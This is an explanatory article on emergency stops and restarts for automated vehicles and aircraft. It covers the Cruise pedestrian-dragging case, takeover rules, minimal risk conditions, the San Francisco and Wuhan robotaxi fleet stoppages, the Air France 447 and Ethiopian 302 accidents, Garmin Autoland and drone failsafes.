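Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg. According to Exponent's analysis in the Cruise filing, the software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. As a result, the car tried to reach the outermost lane, away from traffic, instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was, as it would have after a frontal impact.

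The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its digital map, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash. A monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected no problem when the car moved off. The mismatch between the wheels eventually triggered a stop, but only because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion.

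Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". About eight minutes after the crash, the emergency crew had to use the car's communication link to ask the assistants to keep it still.

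Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote assistants, and that after a collision no vehicle should move until the location of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone under the vehicle. He suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

The Cruise car had a context-sensitive shutdown, which selected the wrong action because its information was wrong. If the car had kept its brakes on, the woman would still have been trapped, but it wouldn't have dragged her. This is a good case for stopping immediately after a collision, when the sensors may be blocked or damaged and someone may be under the wheels. It is weaker evidence about other stops, because reaching the shoulder is much more beneficial when a car has only lost its GPS signal on a motorway. Koopman's brief wait would still let the car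 clear the lane once somebody had confirmed that it was safe to move.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. The company said the car would have remained stationary with its new software, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

### How long a driver gets to take over

Some automated cars have a person in the driving seat who can take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for extended periods on motorway-type roads. While active, such a system drives the car in place of the driver, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

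When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a warning called a transition demand, which it must intensify after no more than four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning, though it may begin at once if there is a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to slow down at no more than 4 m/s², the same rate as the gentle stop in the motorway example. It may brake harder very briefly to get the driver's attention, or if there is a severe fault. The regulation covers emergency braking for imminent collisions separately.

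The regulation originally had the car stop within its lane. The amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157*. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and about another 160 while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The whole procedure can therefore take more than half a kilometre. That distance is acceptable if the system is only leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, but not if it can no longer detect the road.

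Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to resume control, but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. The median time was about four and a half seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about six for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. People often respond faster in an emergency, and these drivers knew they were in an experiment, so the figures don't apply directly to real roads. The range matters more than the median here because the minimal risk manoeuvre is meant for drivers who take 26 seconds or have fallen asleep.

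After taking hold of the wheel, the driver also needs time to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, so a system that hands over at the last moment can meet its deadline and still leave the driver unable to drive safely.

### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to take over. When the automated system can no longer drive, the regulation requires a minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop. The vehicle may move again only after the automated system, or a person on board or working remotely, has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

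It is doubtful whether this rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. Cruise's car was still driving to a place its software classed as suitable for stopping, so the restriction on leaving such a place might not have applied. And if a system has misjudged a collision, its own check may repeat the mistake. Kröger and Brettin cite a 2024 ISO standard that always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes driving. They find little guidance on what to do if the cause can't be removed, or if the vehicle can drive only with reduced performance.

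The UN's forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. New UN vehicle regulations don't take effect immediately; the UN record for Regulation 157 is dated June 2020 and gives January 2021 as its entry into force. On the same timetable, a regulation approved in June 2026 wouldn't bind manufacturers until early 2027, so in October 2026 they were still working under Regulation 157 and EU and national rules.

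Passengers in a robotaxi can usually ask it to stop. According to Engadget, Waymo's app and in-car screen have a "Pull Over" command that makes the car look for a safe place to stop. Tesla's Cybercab has a similar option and a Stop button between the cabin lights. Zoox has an emergency call button that connects passengers to support staff, who bring the vehicle to a safe stopping point.

A passenger may notice an emergency that the car hasn't detected, such as a heart attack or smoke in the cabin, but probably hasn't checked the traffic behind. "Pull Over" sensibly accounts for both by letting the passenger decide to end the journey and the car choose where to stop. Its weakness is delay, because someone who smells smoke may reasonably want to get out before the car has found a lay-by. People also need to see at once that the car has received the request, as with passenger alarms on trains.

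### Must a minimal risk condition be safe?

The manoeuvre is supposed to end in a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International, the engineering body whose J3016 document supplies much of the vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that a user or the automated system may bring about "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". The definition sets no upper limit on the remaining risk, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night could qualify if moving it or driving on would have been more dangerous.

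In SAE's scheme, a level 3 automated car relies on a human to take over when it asks, while a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith continues a four-year push for a minimum level of safety that a stop must meet to count as such a condition. Without that minimum, a company can describe a car as level 4 because it stops. Smith argues that if the car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at level 3.

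He also reports that SAE may change the name to "mitigated risk condition", which he considers unfortunate. The new name would be more accurate, since "minimal" suggests that very little risk remains. But a manufacturer could still treat any standstill as good enough.

Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. They argue that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds what people accept. They also avoid calling the stopped condition "safe", because the meaning of that word depends on the audience. The EU legal definition they quote, however, equates the two by describing the manoeuvre as "stopping the vehicle in a safe condition (i.e. minimal risk conditions)".

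There are reasons to leave the SAE definition unchanged. J3016 defines terms for describing driving systems and, as Koopman notes, disclaims any safety scope. Adding a minimum level of safety to the definition would require a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. It would also leave engineers without a term for stops that fall below the threshold but are still the safest option available. For example, if a car lost its steering in a tunnel with no shoulder, stopping in the lane might be the best thing it could do.

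These objections apply to writing the floor into a vocabulary document, but an approval rule could impose one without changing the definition. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting a car's ODD to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end at an acceptable level of risk, even if the car could otherwise drive elsewhere. Under such a rule, the steering failure in the tunnel would count as evidence that the manufacturer shouldn't have let the car drive there. The drawback is that the rule could exclude many tunnels, bridges and motorways without shoulders, which human drivers use every day with no better place to stop.

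## What happens when a whole fleet stops, and how does it start again?

A stopping place that suits one car may not have room for a hundred. Kröger and Brettin studied only private cars, but they note that a road shoulder might not have enough space for several vehicles from the same fleet. A hundred robotaxis parked nose to tail, at six metres each, would need 600 metres of kerb. If they stop at junctions instead, they can block buses, ambulances, each other and the tow trucks sent to remove them.

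Cars in a fleet are also likely to stop at the same time, because they run the same software, often depend on the same mobile networks, and call the same remote assistants. An assistant can usually help one car quickly, but not hundreds at once.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Videos on social media showed some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped before the darkened junctions and others in the middle of them (Fortune, 2025).

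Waymo gave its first full explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply and the assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

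In January, the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis, questioned the company. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service.

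In the affected area, the fleet made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo warned that some of these stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals. But the 96 percent figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because it would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving away. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once.

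*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Seven of the incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

At 5:32 p.m. the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent the robotaxi companies the first of two messages to avoid the area. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Meanwhile, the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline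 that day, which lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold.

Waymo's and the city's accounts don't entirely agree. A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department recorded three. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, whereas the city had records of at least four. The city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the robotaxis' effects from those of the power cut, but it believes its busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

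The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The cars had stopped taking new passengers but were still on the road, and they had to find somewhere to park or cross the same dark junctions to get back to their depots.

### What critics inferred

Soon after the outage, Smith offered three explanations, which he called speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. The first was plausible because the power cut had also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

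Waymo's account is closest to the third explanation, since the company described a backlog and didn't mention lost connections or rejected advice. But even a well-managed queue will grow if too few people answer it. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March how many remote operators it had for each car, and it has claimed confidentiality for the detailed data on where and for how long its cars stopped. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay came from staffing and how much from how Waymo handled requests.

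Both state regulators said they were looking into the outage, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The commission's questions produced the best figures available, but they come from the company and the city, not from an independent investigation. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA's account of the hearing, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent of Waymo's 1,593 stops.

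### How the queue grows

A remote-assistance team can go from coping easily to failing within minutes. To use invented numbers, suppose a company has 70 assistants and each request takes one minute on average, so the team can answer 70 requests a minute.

If requests arrive at random and vary in length as call-centre models usually assume, then at 50 requests a minute about one in 200 has to wait, for an average of three seconds. Even at 65 requests a minute, the average wait is only about five seconds.

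If a power cut raises the rate to 100 requests a minute, the team, which can answer 70, falls behind by 30 every minute. After *t* minutes, 30*t* cars are waiting, and a new request will wait about 30*t*/70 minutes for an answer.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 8.6 minutes |

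If the rate drops back to 50 after twenty minutes, the team can clear only 20 waiting requests a minute, so delays continue for another half an hour while it catches up. A manager who watches only waiting times will therefore get little warning.

The queue can't grow forever in a real fleet, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. But the queue levels off only once much of the fleet is standing still. Stopped cars can also get in the way of others, which then need help too.

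The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. If they answer strictly in turn, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind hundreds that are doing no harm. Smith noticed that some Waymos in San Francisco were blocking other Waymos, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate problem. Waymo said at the March hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage.

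### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan seems to have had a different cause. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road that evening, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. Some of the stopped cars were on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

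Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers spent almost two hours inside, according to HotNews.ro's *Zeci de robotaxiuri s-au oprit în mijlocul drumului într-un oraș din China* (2026). The police reported no injuries.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article about the service's return, repeats one passenger's account. The car turned a corner and stopped, and a message on the screen told the passenger that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button. A customer-service agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and said the passenger could get out.

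The police's preliminary explanation was a "system failure", which is too vague to identify a cause. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping where they were. It also says that several cars behind ran into the back of them. No official finding supports these claims so far. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation, but in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause.

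If the commentary is right, extra remote assistants wouldn't have prevented the stoppage, because the cars couldn't contact them. The cars would have needed to find a better stopping place on their own. Stopping in a live lane of a fast road is about the worst outcome for a single car, and the same rule apparently caused it across the fleet.

### Keeping a fleet from blocking the city

The most effective way to shorten a queue is usually to reduce the number of requests the cars send. In the example above, 30 more assistants would barely match the 100 requests a minute, but if the cars could handle half of those cases without help, the original 70 assistants could cope easily. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. William Riggs,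 an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without confirmation.

China may make this kind of independence compulsory. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, a draft national standard completed in June would require an automated vehicle to choose a reasonable response by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

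However, a car that checks with a person less often will act on more of its own mistakes, and because the whole fleet runs the same software, many cars can make the same mistake. I think cars should still handle dark traffic signals more independently, since human drivers manage them without calling anyone, but that independence is harder to defend where a wrong guess could put a car among road workers.

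An operator can also stagger the stop. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots "in waves", so that they wouldn't all enter the congested streets at once. A better plan would clear the approaches to hospitals and fire stations first and limit how many cars park in one street. Staggering works when the cars can still drive safely, but if the software has become dangerous, it leaves some cars driving with the fault for longer.

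Reserve staff help only if they can start quickly. In the example, a reserve team that took twenty minutes to log on would find 600 cars already waiting. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup connections matter too. Smith said he hadn't asked Waymo whether it had links through several mobile networks or an alternative to them. A second network would help if a power cut disabled the first, but not if the company's own servers failed. A link that can move or halt a whole fleet also needs protection from attackers.

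Companies also need people at the scene. During San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, several automated vehicles stalled in traffic, and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks couldn't get through the congestion, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city.

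Local emergency officials in California can also order automated vehicles out of an area by electronically declaring a temporary exclusion zone. The manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. These requirements are part of new rules that California approved on 28 April 2026, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state's other robotaxi regulator. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

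These rules directly address the failures around Grant Avenue, but the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, which a boxed-in car can't carry out. The Fourth of July stoppage happened three days after the provisions took effect, even though a geofence (a digital boundary meant to keep cars out of an area) was supposed to manage the traffic.

### California's freeway ban

Regulators can restrict a fleet without stopping all of it. In November 2026, for example, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from one kind of road.

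On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV responded on 11 November by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit.

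The California DMV's order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The order has no fixed end date. Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then review the evidence and decide whether freeway driving can resume.

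The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets in California. The company also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions such testing only outside California, and the other reports leave unclear whether Waymo may also test in the state.

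A partial stop like this avoids most of the dangers of a sudden one. The company can change the routes it offers, so no car has to halt in a live lane, and most of the service continues. It also keeps the cars off the roads where a bad stop is most dangerous. But it can only contain a fault that is limited to those roads. City streets also have construction zones and emergency vehicles, so if the cars have trouble recognising them, the ban makes the consequences less severe but doesn't fix the cause.

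### Leaving a minimal risk condition

A stopped car can stay where it is, "limp" to a better place or rejoin traffic. Under the EU rules on minimal risk conditions, it can move only once the car or a person has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

German and Swiss law are more specific about the remote operator's role, according to Kröger and Brettin. The operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes and approves one. In Germany, the stationary car can also request an alternative from the operator and carry it out if it accepts it. That makes Smith's second explanation for the San Francisco jams a practical concern, because the car and the operator might each reject the other's suggestions (although the operator can turn the automated system off if necessary). In Switzerland, if the automated system can't leave its stopping place by itself, only a driver at the scene may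 move it. That may be sensible for one broken-down car, but moving a hundred stranded robotaxis this way would require many drivers.

None of this fills the gaps that Kröger and Brettin find in the rules for cars with a persistent fault or a partial failure, such as a car that has lost its backup power supply but otherwise drives normally. The EU leaves the instructions for taking over to the manufacturer's operating manual.

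Even when the cause of a stop has gone, rejoining traffic may be the wrong choice. Suppose a car pulls onto a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain, and the rain then ends. The car is fit to drive again, but it has to accelerate into fast traffic, and the rain might return. The operator may reasonably leave it there for a while. If a component has failed, driving slowly to the next exit could be safer than a long wait beside lorries, or it could cause a crash on the way. Waiting is also risky because the traffic around the car can change. Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator may sometimes have only unacceptable options, and that this could create legal problems.

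The operator also has to make this decision relying mainly on information from the stopped car, whose sensors may be what failed. He or she may be supervising several other cars and may have had little to do until they all stopped. Kröger and Brettin expect this sudden increase in workload to lead to mistakes.

### Restarting a fleet

They leave fleets for further work, but checking each car separately isn't enough when the cause is shared. If a hundred cars stopped because a server failed, each could pass its own health check once the connection returned, and they would all stop again if the server failed again. Someone therefore has to confirm that the shared fault is gone before releasing any cars, and then release them in batches. If each human check took ten minutes, the 70 assistants in the earlier example would need about two hours to clear 829 cars.

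Waymo resumed service in San Francisco the day after the power cut, except in the areas that still had no electricity. That was a fairly easy decision because anyone could see whether the traffic lights were working. Apollo Go took about four months to return in Wuhan. From August, users could hail its cars again in some outlying districts, although people in one of them struggled to get a ride. Starting on quieter roads limits the harm if the fault recurs, but Baidu hasn't disclosed the cause, so passengers can't judge whether it has fixed the fault.

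Waymo had already stopped and restarted its freeway service once before the November ban. The company paused it voluntarily in May because of problems in construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed it in July. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite those corrective actions and an earlier restriction.

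## How can an automated aircraft be halted in flight?

A robotaxi can stop and stay where it is, but an aeroplane can't, because its wings hold it up only while air flows over them. At a given angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, lift grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the same wing supports a quarter of the weight. Pilots can compensate by raising the nose, which increases the angle of attack. But if the aeroplane keeps slowing in level flight, the wing eventually passes a critical angle at which the smooth flow breaks away and lift drops, which is called a stall.

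Losing engine power is less immediately dangerous for an airliner than for a drone with four rotors. A typical airliner glides roughly 15 kilometres for each kilometre of height it loses, so from 35,000 feet (10.7 kilometres) it can cover about 160 kilometres. The drone can hover on the spot, but if its motors stop at 100 metres it reaches the ground in about four and a half seconds, ignoring air resistance.

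Halting an automated aircraft can mean disconnecting the automation and giving a pilot control, flying a simpler pattern such as a circle, landing, or, with nobody on board, deliberately bringing the aircraft down. Disconnection is the closest to pressing an emergency stop button, and the investigations of the Air France 447 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 accidents show how it can fail. Neither aircraft used modern machine learning. The Air France aircraft had a conventional autopilot, and the software that pushed down the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft's nose followed fixed rules. The accidents provide little evidence of how often a learned system would fail, but the safety of disconnecting one would also depend on the condition in which it leaves the aircraft and crew.

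### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. At 02:10 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) concluded in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

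The A330 nearly passed Critch and Krueger's test for a safe handoff. It was level and had plenty of altitude, working engines and two qualified pilots, but the pilots didn't know what had just happened.

The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, but he didn't correct it enough. The captain's-side airspeed display first recovered after only 29 seconds of wrong readings, but less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range of speeds and angles in which it could keep flying. It reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

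The French report, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes the pilot's excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The cockpit displays showed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and one message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, guidance bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose further. At high altitude, neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or following the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

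The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle they couldn't trigger the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by mistakenly pulling up again, which silenced it.

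It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect, since it no longer had a reliable airspeed reading. But a simpler fallback might have held pitch and thrust steady while the crew diagnosed the problem. The airspeed procedure already relied on pilots to set suitable values for both where necessary.

To be safe, such a fallback would have needed settings worked out in advance for the aircraft's weight and altitude, because keeping the last settings would have left too little thrust. The crew had slowed the aircraft slightly just before the disconnection, so the engine fans were turning at 84 percent of their reference speed, and level flight needed about 95 percent. When the automatic control dropped out, a function on the A330 locked the thrust at the lower value.

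Most handovers of this kind end well. The BEA studied other losses of airspeed in cruise and found that those crews hadn't used the emergency manoeuvre either, and that many had doubted the stall warning. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had considered the risk under control because the known cases hadn't involved large departures from the flight path. In their safety model, they assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On Air France 447, the pilots' surprise undermined both steps, so a good written procedure didn't help them.

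### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 faced a different problem, because they identified the right system to stop and stopped it. Their Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never read more than 15.3, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian investigators' final report.

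The false reading triggered MCAS, software that moved the aircraft's stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The stabilizer is the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" it, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. On the investigators' scale, 4 units is neutral and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

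| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stabilizer position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trimmed nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acted again, until the captain overrode it with nine seconds of nose-up trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cut off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commanded nose-down again, and nothing moved | 2.3 |
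| 05:43:11 | With the electric trim back on, the crew made two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acted for about five seconds | 1.0 |

The cutout switches worked, and the next MCAS command had no effect. But they also disabled the electric trim switches on the pilots' control wheels, and they left the stabilizer well short of its take-off setting of 5.6 units. The pilots could then move it only by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

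The pilots couldn't turn the wheel. The first officer tried a little over a minute after the cutout and said it wasn't working. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, which summarises the voice transcript, describes both pilots straining at the wheel. The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 85 percent greater at 340 knots than at 250. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots at the cutout, with its engines still near take-off power, and its speed later settled between 360 and 375 knots.

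The pilots could still hold the nose up by pulling on the column, and the aircraft climbed from 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200. But this took an average pull of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes, and the nose tended to drop when only one of them was pulling. They eventually switched the electric trim back on, apparently to relieve the load, and tried unsuccessfully to engage the autopilot. MCAS then moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The recordings end 23 seconds later, with the aircraft diving at about 500 knots.

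The French and Ethiopian investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. In a press release, BEA (2023) accepts the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wants more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated. According to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, BEA's criticisms include that the crew used the electric trim too little after the nose-down commands and didn't reduce thrust. The Ethiopian report faults the manufacturer for not giving crews procedures on MCAS in training or in the operating manual.

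Both criticisms can be true. If the crew had used electric trim for several more seconds before the cutout and reduced thrust, they could probably have flown the aircraft by hand. But a cutout that depends on those other steps is a sequenced stop, like the shutdown of a chemical plant, and the pilots had to perform it under alarms within a minute of the first MCAS command. Earlier 737s had separate cutout switches for the autopilot's trim and the pilots' electric trim. A switch that stopped only MCAS would have left the crew with electric trim, their best means of reversing MCAS's commands.

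### Emergency autoland

On some small aircraft, Garmin's Autoland can take over when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on distance, runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Meanwhile, it shows the passengers instructions on the cockpit screens.

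NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport* reports that the system announces its route and planned landing to air traffic control. Controllers need this information because the system can't negotiate with other aircraft as a pilot would, so they have to keep those aircraft out of its way. Victorian railway guards similarly laid detonators behind a stopped train to warn approaching trains.

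A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the controls. Cancelling has to be quick, in case the system makes a bad choice or somebody has started it by accident. But if the pilot were unconscious and a passenger pressed either one, nobody would be flying the aircraft.

According to Garmin, the Autoland system was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025 (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, at about 2:20 p.m. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating (AVBrief, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*).

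Early reports wrongly said that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator's account in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), two pilots were on board, without passengers, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen. They put on oxygen masks, a separate emergency descent mode came on automatically, and the pilots then let Autoland continue. Nobody needed medical treatment, according to AOPA, the aircraft owners' and pilots' association. The next day, AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports, a crew flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, presumably because it didn't need a pressurised cabin at that height.

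Garmin's initial statement confirmed only the activation and the successful landing, so the explanation of why the pilots left the system on comes from their employer. If that explanation is right, the landing shows that Autoland can complete a real flight, but it didn't test the system with an incapacitated pilot and frightened passengers. Unlike the crew of Air France 447, these pilots could choose when to take control and had time to watch the automation before deciding.

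### When a drone loses its control link

A drone has nobody on board to take over, so its designers have to decide in advance what steps it should take if the remote pilot can't reach it.

1. The drone detects that the signal has been missing for longer than a set time, which prevents it from reacting to every brief dropout.
2. It holds its position. A multirotor hovers and a fixed-wing drone circles, giving the link a chance to recover.
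3. It returns, usually by climbing to a preset height that should clear obstacles and then flying to its launch point.
4. It lands there, or where it is if it can't get back.
5. If it can no longer fly under control, or is about to enter airspace where it could hit an aircraft, it ends the flight by cutting its motors and, if it has a parachute, releasing it. This is flight termination.

The documentation for PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes a version of this sequence. In recent versions, most failsafes first put the drone into a hold for five seconds by default, giving the operator time to notice and override the next action. The drone then takes the action the operator has configured, such as returning or landing. If several failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the most severe of their actions. If the drone's position estimate is too poor for it to return, it can land or simply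 descend instead. Termination turns off the flight controllers and sends preset values to the motors and other outputs, which can release a parachute. Termination is disabled by default, which is sensible because a false alarm would destroy a healthy drone.

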